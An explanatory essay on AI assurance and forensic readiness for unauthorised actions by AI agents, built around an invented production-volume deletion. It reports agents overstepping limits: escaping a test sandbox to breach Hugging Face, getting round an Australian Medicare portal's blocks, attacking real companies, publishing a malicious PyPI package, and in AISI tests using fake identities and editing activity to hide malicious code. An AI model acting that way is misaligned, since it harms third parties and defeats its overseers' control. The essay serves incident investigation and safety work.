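# AI assurance and AI incident forensics: what an organisation must be able to reconstruct after an unauthorised agent action

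## AI agents, assurance and forensic investigation

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a series of actions it chooses, with little or no human direction between them. People use agents to write software, prepare research reports, make purchases and sort email. Occasionally an agent takes an unauthorised action, meaning one outside the authority people gave it, even if the software allowed the action. The organisation running the agent then has to establish what the agent did and why, largely from records the organisation chose to keep beforehand.

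Assurance and forensic investigation both depend on those records. Assurance uses evidence and review to give justified confidence that a system has the properties its makers or operators claim. Forensic investigation preserves, examines and interprets records to establish what happened and why, in a way others can check. Both are older than AI agents, but agents add a new difficulty because their behaviour depends heavily on text that software assembles for each step, and nobody can consult that text later unless someone arranged to store it.

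### How an agent works

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses "scaffolding" for the code that structures the model's inputs, handles its outputs and connects it to tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this code in some detail for Codex CLI, an OpenAI programming agent that runs on the user's own computer. Products differ, but the basic loop is much the same elsewhere. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models that use tools in a loop.

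The software first assembles the context, which is everything the model receives for one response. In Codex, this includes general instructions, a list of available tools with descriptions, a message about file and network permissions, the agent's working folder and, at the end, the user's request. Each message also has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

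The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for software to perform an action such as running a command or sending a message. The model does not carry out the action itself. The surrounding software checks the request against any rules the operator has set, then runs it, refuses it or waits for a person to approve it. The amount of checking depends on the tool. Codex confines its own command-running tool to a sandbox, a restricted part of the machine, but Bolin points out that tools from other suppliers are outside that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

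It helps to distinguish rules that the model reads from rules that software enforces. The permissions message in Codex describes the sandbox to the model, but the sandbox would still apply without the message. The model will usually follow a rule that exists only in its context, but nothing else prevents the model from breaking it.

After a tool runs, the software adds the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model, which either makes another tool call or finishes. An agent might repeat this loop hundreds of times for a single request. In Codex, each new prompt normally contains the previous one unchanged, with the new items at the end. This is done so that the provider can reuse earlier computation, but it also helps investigators, because the last prompt of a short run contains the history of that run.

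Retrieval makes it harder to reconstruct what an agent's model read. Many agents do not load all their information at the start. They hold file paths, stored queries or web links and fetch the contents when needed, an approach that Anthropic calls "just in time". What the model read therefore depends on choices it made during the run and on what each file contained when the agent fetched it.

The other is compaction, the automatic summarising of a long conversation. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has the model summarise the conversation and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance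 only becomes apparent later". Operators can't always inspect what survived, because part of Codex's compacted conversation is encrypted. Even without compaction, models recall information less accurately as the context grows, so an instruction can remain in the context but have little effect.

Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, described a loss of this sort in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, an autonomous agent running on a Mac mini, to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing without her approval. In a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Yue explained that this had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost the instruction. It kept issuing commands while she typed orders to stop, until she ran to the machine and halted it.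 Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists only an attempt to delete emails. Both reports rest on Yue's own account, as does the explanation that compaction removed the instruction. Saved copies of the context from before and after compaction would show whether the instruction was lost, and the mail server's records would show how much email was deleted.

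### Assurance, forensics and readiness

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives several definitions of assurance, some of which cover only the security controls of an information system. A broader one, from the international standard ISO/IEC 15026-1:2019, is "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". According to the accompanying notes, assurance is typically relative to specific claims and comes from methods that generate credible evidence. For example, a reviewer can test the claim that an agent cannot delete a storage volume unless a person has approved the deletion of that particular volume, by reading the configuration, trying to break the rule and checking past runs. The claim that the agent is safe is too loose to support much assurance. For larger systems, a developer may assemble specific claims into a safety case, which is a structured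 argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The standard account of digital forensics, also published by NIST, is *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006). It defines digital forensics, in short, as the use of science to identify, collect, examine and analyse data without altering it, while keeping a strict chain of custody. The process has four phases. In collection, investigators find and copy the relevant data. In examination, they extract the parts of particular interest. In analysis, they use those parts to answer the questions that prompted the investigation. In reporting, they describe the results, the methods and any further work that remains. Kent and colleagues intend forensics to be used well beyond legal cases, including for internal policy violations, operational faults and accidental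 damage. Most unauthorised actions by agents will probably fall under one of these.

This work produces a reconstruction, an account of the incident in which the investigator ties each statement to a record or marks it as inference or unknown. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, criticise current practice for conflating what occurred in an incident involving agents, what caused it, and who is answerable for it. Each question needs its own standard of evidence. A log of commands may establish what occurred without settling the cause or who is answerable.

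A chain of custody is a dated record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence since its collection and what each person did with it. It lets an outsider rule out tampering or a mix-up. For digital evidence, investigators usually also compute a hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if even one character of the file changes. They compute it when they copy the file and again when they rely on the copy. Comparing the hashes can reveal only changes made after copying. If someone edited an agent's transcript (the recorded sequence of its inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results) before the investigator copied it, the hashes will still match even though the transcript is wrong.

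Forensic readiness is the preparation an organisation does before an incident so that it will have usable evidence afterwards. Tan (2001), in *Forensic Readiness*, introduced the term with two objectives, to maximise the ability to collect credible digital evidence and to minimise the cost of forensic work during an incident. Tan had judged a contest in which 13 participants analysed disk images from a single compromised computer. The intruders had spent about two hours on it. The participants needed 40 billable hours on average to work out what had happened, and some took over 80, not counting the time to copy the disks or restore the system. One old contest is weak evidence for any general ratio, but it shows that an investigation can take much longer than the intrusion. Tan warned that "What is not logged is lost", and the paper's practical advice included sending logs to a separate machine,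 synchronising clocks and deciding in advance what to record.

The idea took its familiar form in 2004, when Robert Rowlingson published *A Ten Step Process for Forensic Readiness*. In his process an organisation:

1. defines the business situations in which it would need digital evidence;
2. identifies the sources of evidence available to it;
3. decides which evidence it must collect;
4. sets up a secure and lawful means of collecting it;
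5. adopts a policy for storing and handling it;
6. directs its monitoring at detecting and deterring major incidents;
7. specifies when an event should become a full formal investigation;
8. trains staff in their role and in the legal sensitivity of evidence;
9. documents a case, based on the evidence, that describes the incident and its impact;
10. obtains legal review of the action it means to take in response.

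Eight of the ten steps are preparation, and an organisation that skips them has little to work with when it reaches the ninth. The second step is the hard one for agents, because the usual inventory of server and network logs leaves out the text that the model was reading. Sardianos and colleagues say that forensic readiness has not reached systems of agents at all. Their proposed design, HANSARD, would capture evidence at five points: when software calls the model, when the agent calls a tool, when it sends a message to another agent, when it writes to memory, and when it delegates its authority to another agent. The operator would also publish, before the agents start work, a signed statement of the evidence that the system will keep, so that an investigator could tell evidence that has gone missing from evidence that nobody planned to collect. HANSARD's thresholds for raising an alarm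 still need calibration, but the list of capture points is useful whether or not anyone builds the rest.

### Seven kinds of record

Ezell and colleagues write that investigators of agent incidents need three broad categories of information: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. A finer division is more practical for an organisation deciding what to keep.

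| Kind of record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Model context | Everything the model received for each response, including instructions, conversation, tool descriptions and tool results |
| Retrieved material | The documents, search results or stored memories that entered the context, in the version the model received |
| Tool access | The tools within the agent's reach, what each could do, and the calls the agent made |
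| Identity | Which agent acted, under which account, and on whose behalf |
| Authorisation checks | Decisions by software outside the model to allow or refuse a particular request, and the rule behind each decision |
| System state | The condition of the affected systems, and of the agent's own software, before and after the action |
| Human approval | What a person approved, when, and what the screen displayed at that moment |

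Retrieved material is, strictly speaking, part of the context, but it deserves separate treatment because each document has its own author and revision history. Someone may have changed a document since the model received it, so the copy on file today may not be the same.

### A running example: the deletion of volume V7

In this invented incident, a company's operations agent manages its servers. A volume is a portion of storage that a server uses as a disk, and a production volume is one that live services depend on.

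At 09:00 the agent is asked to free disk space on a reporting server. Its conversation is long, so the software summarises it automatically, and the summary omits the instruction "do not touch production volumes". The agent retrieves a runbook, a written procedure for operating a system, whose latest revision wrongly lists volume V7 as disposable. The agent works through a service account, a login for software rather than people. Three agents share this account, and its policy permits deletion. At 09:12 an engineer approves "clean up unused volumes" on a screen that does not name V7. At 09:14 the agent deletes V7, a production volume.

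Several of the records, read singly, make the deletion look routine. The account was valid and its policy allowed the operation. The runbook listed the volume as disposable, and a human being had approved a clean-up two minutes earlier. The prohibition existed only as a sentence in the conversation, so a company that kept the summary and discarded the original would have no trace of it. The company must now answer these questions:

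- What exactly did the agent do? The command that removed V7 may not have been the only destructive one between 09:00 and 09:14.
- What was in the model's context when it requested the deletion? If the instruction had gone, the fault lies at least partly with the summarising. If it was still there, the model acted against it.
- Which revision of the runbook did the agent retrieve, who made the mistaken change, and was it a mistake?
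- Which of the three agents used the shared account at 09:14?
- Who gave the agent its task, and did that person have the authority to order the deletion of a production volume?
- What did the authorisation check test? It may have looked only at whether the account could delete volumes, and never at which volume.
- What did the engineer see, and what did the engineer believe the approval covered?
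- Did the approval really come before the deletion? Only two minutes separate them, so a clock that runs three minutes slow on one system would reverse their order in the records.
- What data did V7 hold, which services have stopped, and does a usable backup exist?
- Would the agent have deleted V7 anyway if the summary had kept the instruction, or if the runbook had been correct?
- Who has been able to alter any of these records since 09:14?
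- Can the company let the other two agents go on working under the same account this afternoon?

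## How assurance and investigation depend on each other

The company that lost V7 can answer most of its questions only if somebody arranged before 09:00 to keep the relevant records. Choosing those records, building the software that saves them and checking that it works are assurance tasks. The investigation, in turn, shows the company which of its beliefs about the agent were wrong. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) places auditing before deployment and forensics after an incident, which is the right order in time but makes the two look more separate than they are.

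### What an investigation needs from assurance

The dependence in this direction rests on five premises:

1. An investigator can establish what an agent did, and what text its model was responding to, mainly from records.
2. Some of those records vanish almost at once unless software saves them at the time.
3. Software saves them only if somebody has specified, built and tested it to do so.
4. A saved record supports a finding only if there are grounds for believing that it is accurate and that nothing is missing.
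5. To call an action unauthorised, the investigator also needs a statement of the agent's limits that somebody wrote before the action.

The first premise has exceptions, because the engineer may remember the approval screen and anyone can see that V7 is gone. But no witness saw the model's context. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of AI evidence by how fast they decay, and the assembled context is second fastest, after the working memory of the chips that run the model. Unless someone saves the context, it is usually lost when the request ends. A model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its training data last much longer, but usually only the developer has them, and the company that suffered the incident can't get them. Most of the evidence that company can get is therefore evidence it had to start saving before the incident.

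Sardianos and colleagues turn the third and fourth premises into a strict rule. In their proposed design, the operator's signed statement of what it will record also limits what any later investigator may conclude. Without protected recording, even a diligent investigation can produce only hypotheses. A claim about cause requires a protected record plus experiments that replay the incident with one element removed. Naming the person or organisation responsible requires matching records from a second, independent organisation. This is probably too strict for everyday use. An unprotected command log that agrees with the storage provider's own log is decent evidence of a deletion, and a company can correct a runbook on less proof than it would need to dismiss an engineer. But the rule is right that nobody can improve the quality of the evidence after the incident.

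The fourth premise, that the log contains every deletion request, is also a matter for assurance. A tester can check it by making deletion requests and looking for them in the log.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten practices that three US agencies published in October 2026 for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the US administration's term for AI.) One is for operators to define each agent's intended security boundaries and scope of actions. The company in the example had not done this properly, so an investigator who had the account's policy but not the original conversation could reasonably conclude that the agent had stayed within its authority.

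### A small safety case, and what the deletion does to it

Safety cases come from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early framework for AI. Under this framework, a developer could argue, for example, that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe or that the measures controlling it are strong enough.

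Suppose the company had written a safety case for its operations agent. The claim would be "the agent cannot delete production data". The argument would be that four safeguards prevent the agent from deleting a production volume, and the evidence would be what the company had on file for each safeguard.

| Premise of the argument | Evidence on file | What the investigation finds |
|---|---|---|
| The model has an instruction not to touch production volumes, and follows it | 200 clean test runs, all too short to trigger summarising | The summary omitted the instruction |
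| The runbook lists only disposable volumes as disposable | A review of an earlier revision | The latest revision listed V7 |
| A person approves every deletion | A setting that sends deletion requests to an approval screen | The engineer approved a general clean-up on a screen that did not name V7 |
| Software checks every deletion request against the account's policy | The policy, and a test in which the check refused a forbidden request | The check ran correctly and allowed the deletion |

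The deletion shows that the top-level claim was false, but its premises fail in different ways. The first was true in the conditions the company tested but false in a long conversation. The second was true until someone revised the runbook. The third is true only on a generous reading, because the engineer approved a category of deletions and the agent chose which volume to delete. The fourth is entirely true but does not support the claim, because the policy lets the account delete any volume.

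The reasoning also has a fault that would remain even if every premise had held. A model that follows instructions, a correct runbook and an attentive engineer make a deletion unlikely, but "cannot" requires a safeguard that would stop the deletion even if the model requested it and the engineer approved it. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the company claimed inability but offered evidence of control. Removing the account's permission to delete production volumes would support the claim, and a tester could check it in minutes by attempting a deletion on a copy of the system.

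A safety case makes claims about how an agent will behave in use, but tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to try, so an incident can refute a claim that passed every test. Assurance needs the investigation because the missing volume shows that something was wrong, but not which premise was faulty. Each possible faulty premise calls for a different repair: longer test conversations, a fresh review after every revision, or a screen that names the volume. The loss alone does not even refute this agent's safety case. Three agents share the account, so the company must first establish that this agent, and not one of the other two, deleted V7.

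OpenAI revised its safeguards after its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxing alone should not be relied on to contain highly capable models. The company now monitors its most capable models in most settings where staff or customers use them, and says the responsible approach is to train them without live internet access.

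### What OpenAI asks of a safety case

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because rigorous arguments are harder to make about AI models than about aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, in which a model pursues something its developer did not intend.

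The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives more of the detail. Developers should:

- penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, and clean up those tasks;
- track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress;
- keep the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning, hidden from automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it;
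- attack their own sandboxes, using versions of the model from the training run itself;
- run live monitoring that can alert a person on call and pause the affected run automatically;
- keep agent transcripts in tamper-proof form, for example in write-once storage, where nobody can alter a file after saving it.

The last item is meant to support investigation. OpenAI says that reliable inquiries need such transcripts and that someone might otherwise edit them by accident. A training run's safety case would therefore include evidence that the developer could investigate the run if it went wrong.

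These are initial guidelines that a company wrote largely for itself, and they apply only to reinforcement learning. They don't cover an agent already working on a company's servers, like the one that deleted V7, although write-once transcripts would be just as useful there. By November 2026, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release.

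### Why a pass mark is weak evidence

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, distrust evidence like the 200 clean test runs in the table. They define log analysis as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs. Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, report only whether the agent passed each task. People then infer from the score that the agent has some capability, that the capability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will be safe to deploy. Any of these inferences can be wrong without the score changing. An agent may pass a programming test by copying the answer from the project's history, or fail because a tool was missing. An agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting a branch of code. If the operations agent had tried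 to delete a production volume during testing but mistyped its name, a company that checked only whether the volume survived would have counted the run as clean.

Kirgis and colleagues' case study is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline customers under a written policy. They examined the logs of 13 models and concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy; eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions; and eight had database or grading errors. On average, an agent's chance of succeeding at a task five times out of five was 20.8% across all 50 tasks and 40.0% across the 25 sound ones. These averages are equivalent to 10.4 and 10 tasks respectively, so the models had almost no consistent success on the faulty half.

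Some of that pattern may come from the method, because the search began with tasks that nearly every agent failed. But Kirgis and colleagues also checked the tasks by hand, and they acknowledge that Cuadron and colleagues had found many of the same faults in 2025. A careful reader of the task files could probably have spotted some of the conflicts without logs, so this result shows that logs are useful but not strictly necessary. The other result is better evidence that they are necessary, because reading the conversation is the only way to tell that a customer talked the agent into a refund. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

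The records that make an evaluation credible are mostly the ones an investigator would want. Kirgis and colleagues say an evaluator needs the full instructions an agent received to decide whether it cheated. Similarly, an investigator needs to know the agent's limits to decide whether an action was unauthorised. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) use logs to check whether an evaluation worked as intended. Their example is a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges. They had to establish the task, the computing environment and what information the agents had about their situation before they could interpret the logs.

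Assurance and investigation can also share methods. Kirgis and colleagues advise anyone searching logs for a rare and serious event, such as an agent deleting a database, to accept false alarms to avoid misses, because a person can easily check a handful of hits. The company could search its old transcripts this way to see whether V7 was the first production volume that any of its agents had tried to delete.

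### Testing whether an incident can be reconstructed

An investigator relies on someone's assurance that the logging works, but the company may discover that it doesn't only when an investigation can't fully establish what happened. Staging an incident is one way to avoid this circularity, because the people who stage it know what happened and can check the investigation's findings against it.

Government guidance is moving in this direction. The October practices include drills, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Participants in a NIST workshop also recommended tabletop exercises on agent failures and better preservation of evidence, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that NIST may extend its log-management guidance to forensic evidence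 from AI systems. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through what they would do. A reconstruction drill asks more of them, because they have to work from the records the company really kept. It could run as follows:

1. A staging group carries out an incident in an isolated copy of the company's systems. For example, an agent deletes a test volume after reading an altered runbook. The group records everything separately and writes an answer key.
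2. The group waits for as long as a real incident might go unnoticed, so that the company's normal rules for deleting old logs take effect.
3. Investigators who had no part in the staging receive a list of questions, such as those about V7, and only the records that the normal systems retained.
4. Someone compares their answers with the key.

Three measures are enough to start with: completeness, the share of questions the investigators answer; correctness, the share of their answers that match the key; and the time each answer takes. If a team answers nine of twelve questions and gets eight right, its completeness is 75% and its correctness 89%. An answer of "unknown" lowers completeness but not correctness. This rightly encourages investigators to admit what they don't know, since a confident mistake can lead the company to fix the wrong thing. To discourage lucky guesses, the scorer should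 count an answer only if the investigators tie it to a record. The scorer should also time each question separately, because the company needs to know within hours whether its other agents can keep working but can wait longer for the history of the runbook.

A poor score may reflect poor records or inexperienced investigators. The company can tell which by giving a second team everything the staging group recorded. If the second team does well, the retained records were probably inadequate. If it also struggles, the company needs better analysts or tools.

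Drills are worth the expense partly because small losses add up. Suppose an investigator needs all seven kinds of record from one run, and that each survives in 95% of runs, independently of the others. The chance that all seven survive is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70.

About three runs in ten will lack at least one of the seven records. Most of those will lack only one, and how much that matters depends on what the investigation needs to establish. Without the approval screen, the company could still establish that the agent deleted V7, but not what the engineer had agreed to. For all seven records to survive in 95% of runs, each would have to survive in about 99.3%.

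The weakest assumption here is that records are lost independently. If all seven pass through the same storage system, they will tend to be lost together. In the extreme case, all seven survive in 95% of runs and none survives in the other 5%. Complete sets are then more common than under independence, but the runs without records cannot be investigated. If the losses never coincided, all seven would survive in 65% of runs. A second copy of each record, with its own independent 5% chance of loss, would raise the chance of having all seven to about 98%. This helps only if the copies can fail separately and the software wrote the record in the first place.

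A few drills a year cannot measure survival rates this high. To show with 95% confidence that a record survives in at least 99.3% of runs, a company would have to check about 410 randomly chosen runs and find the record in every one. A script can do this on ordinary runs, because it only has to confirm that the files exist and open correctly. The company can then use its drills to test the harder question of whether people can work out what happened from the files.

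### Objections

Perfect records would not have saved V7. If the company could make only one improvement, it should remove the account's permission to delete production volumes. But records help prevent the next incident because they provide realistic material for testing new safeguards. OpenAI ran its expanded monitoring over the recorded activity from the Hugging Face intrusion. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face.

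This was the company's own test, on an incident its engineers already knew about, so the result probably overstates how well the system works. There is some evidence from live use. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In another test, OpenAI put a model back into a small set of internal environments where it had earlier misbehaved, with new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. All of these tests required a record of the original behaviour.

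Record-keeping can also become a formality if staff complete the safety case and collect logs but nobody reads either until something breaks. In the invented safety case, the review of an outdated runbook is already a sign of this. Legal duties to keep logs could make the problem worse, because a company might satisfy an inspector with files that are useless to an investigator. Drills are a partial remedy because they are scored on the answers investigators produce rather than on the files kept. A company can also make working records a condition of running the agent at all. Similarly, under the October practices, according to The Vanguard USA, operators should confirm that logging, monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident. But drills can become a formality too, especially if the same people stage the same deletion every year. Someone outside the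 team should choose the scenario, and some scenarios should involve an agent that did nothing wrong, so that investigators don't learn to assume someone or something is at fault.

The strongest objection is that a team that certified a system has a stake in the findings of any investigation into it, even if everyone on the team is honest. If the team that wrote the V7 safety case investigated the deletion, it could truthfully report that an engineer had approved a clean-up, and stop there. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a framework in which OpenAI researchers report incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. Those leaders are likely to share responsibility for the safeguards that failed. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* notes that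 the company acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public. This is evidence about disclosure rather than the quality of OpenAI's investigations, but whoever decides which incidents to investigate could also leave out the awkward ones.

The objection is sound, but assurance and investigation can depend on each other's results without sharing staff. Inside an organisation, the investigators should report to a manager who did not approve the system. They should decide which incidents to open, and read the records directly instead of asking the system's owners for extracts. The people who wrote the safety case still have to explain how the system works, and afterwards they should answer each finding in writing. Separating investigators by subject is not enough to make them independent. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI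 uses separate automated investigators for security and alignment, but both belong to the company whose models they examine.

Outside investigators may lack access to the evidence they need. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant, built on another company's model, makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider can inspect the model and its training data, and concludes with high confidence that corrupted training examples caused the behaviour. The firm has its own logs but no access to the model, and reaches its conclusion with medium confidence. The regulator is the most independent of the three but reaches the weakest conclusion, because it sees little beyond the assistant's outputs and the provider has updated the model before the regulator examines it.

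An outside investigator therefore needs access close to an insider's. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their access may include source code, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on the work. The agreements cover assessments of models and safeguards, not incident investigations, but the same access would serve for both. A small company with no separate investigators could borrow an engineer from another department for minor incidents and pay an outside firm for serious ones, provided it has decided beforehand which records that firm may see.

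## What makes an agent's action unauthorised

The company calls the operations agent's deletion of V7 unauthorised, even though the agent's account had permission to delete volumes and an engineer had just approved a clean-up. "Authorised" can mean four things, and an investigator has to check each separately.

| | Question | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Software permission | Did the software let the action through? | The permissions in force at that moment, and the record of the decision |
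| Delegated authority | Did whoever gave the agent its authority have that authority to give? | The record of who assigned and approved the work, and what that person's role allowed |
| Task scope | Did the action fall within the task? | The original instructions, with any written limits |
| Owner's consent | Did the owner of the affected system agree? | A contract, terms of service, access settings or the owner's own statement |

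The answers can differ in any combination. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that a purchasing agent may be allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. Its account might still be able to do both. If a junior employee tells an agent to raise everyone's travel allowance and the payroll system accepts the change, the software permitted the change and the task included it, but the employee had no such authority to give the agent. A customer may be entitled to ask an agent to buy a ticket even though the website's terms forbid automated purchases. An expired password can stop an agent from doing something that everyone concerned wants done.

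An action is unauthorised if it exceeds the agent's delegated authority or the scope of its task, even if the software allowed it. The system owner's consent matters because an operator can't give an agent authority over somebody else's system. Within a single company, the operator usually owns the affected system too, so consent and delegated authority are much the same. V7 falls outside the task's scope because the instruction about production volumes still applied even though a summary left it out.

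The evidence has to date from the moment of the action. Infosecurity Magazine points out that a policy of giving agents minimal access does not prove that a particular agent had minimal access when the incident occurred. It also argues that an agent's authority should match its current task, not just the access it received at deployment.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, using seven models and two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of those runs. No agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure what the models could do.

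In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also used Tor, an anonymity network, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, which set off AISI's alert. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

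AISI's network permitted the connections, although some of GitHub's controls did not. AISI could authorise attacks on its simulated networks, but it had no authority over a stranger's project and so could not delegate any to the agent. GitHub confirmed that the activity violated its terms of service, so it had not consented.

Task scope is harder to settle because, as AISI acknowledges, it did not tell the agents to refrain from using the open internet in this way or from social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attack). It had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told. AISI had also misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the intended scope. Those agents had some reason to look outside it, but others had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended and still behaved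 this way.

An unwritten limit is enough to rule out fake identities and malicious code, since nobody could reasonably think a test on simulated networks allowed them. It would be little help in a borderline case, such as an agent that opened a GitHub account under an invented name just to download a tool.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

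### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases where agents had access by mistake. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a Claude model gained access to real systems or published malicious code that did so. Three organisations suffered breaches.

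Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into another machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where the model could look. The machines did have internet access, because Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other.

The evaluation network allowed the models' outbound traffic, and some of the victims' software gave them access. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. A service without a login technically permits access, but that doesn't mean its owner has agreed to a break-in.

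The attacks on real companies are better read as outside the task's scope. The prompt told the models to break into machines and find the flag, but it also described a simulation, and permission to attack anything in a simulation doesn't extend to a real company that happens to be reachable. Read literally, the prompt did cover what the models did, but even then Anthropic had no authority over those companies to delegate.

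The models reacted differently as signs accumulated that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation in four runs and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In every run its written reasoning eventually recognised the system as real, but it carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It had written beforehand that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour, and one belonged to a security company whose credentials the model then used.
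- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after noticing that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the challenge.

The models' reasoning does not change whether their actions were authorised. A mistaken belief cannot create authority, so the research model's intrusion was unauthorised from the start, even though the model later stopped. Their reasoning does affect the explanation, and therefore the repair. Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. This conclusion is convenient for Anthropic, which sells the models. It fits the research model reasonably well, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because correcting the network settings would not change how that model responds to evidence that its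 target is real. Anthropic says it would need more testing before drawing conclusions about the differences between models.

### The Medicare portal

In the third case, an OpenAI agent doing ordinary research on public medical spending opened non-public files on 18 June 2026 on an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency concerned, 84 days later, on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox.

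In *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026), the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says the portal's blocks told the agent "no" and it found a way around them. OpenAI says its models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend", and that its review found no evidence of access to patient records. The defence minister, Richard Marles, says the portal held aggregated data and no individual medical histories.

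The blocks are good evidence that the owner did not consent. Making part of a website public does not open the rest, and here the owner's software had refused some of the agent's requests. Whether the software permitted the access is less clear, because the portal then apparently delivered the files by another route. The agent might have guessed the address of an unprotected file or exploited a flaw in the login system. Either would count as getting around a block, but exploiting a flaw is more serious. An investigator would naturally check the portal's server logs to find out which happened.

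Reading published figures was plainly part of the task. An investigator would need the agent's instructions, which OpenAI would have to provide, to establish whether anything in the task encouraged it to go further. Infosecurity Magazine recommends that operators make it visible when an agent looks for another route after a refusal. Here that would have shown OpenAI when the agent went beyond ordinary research.

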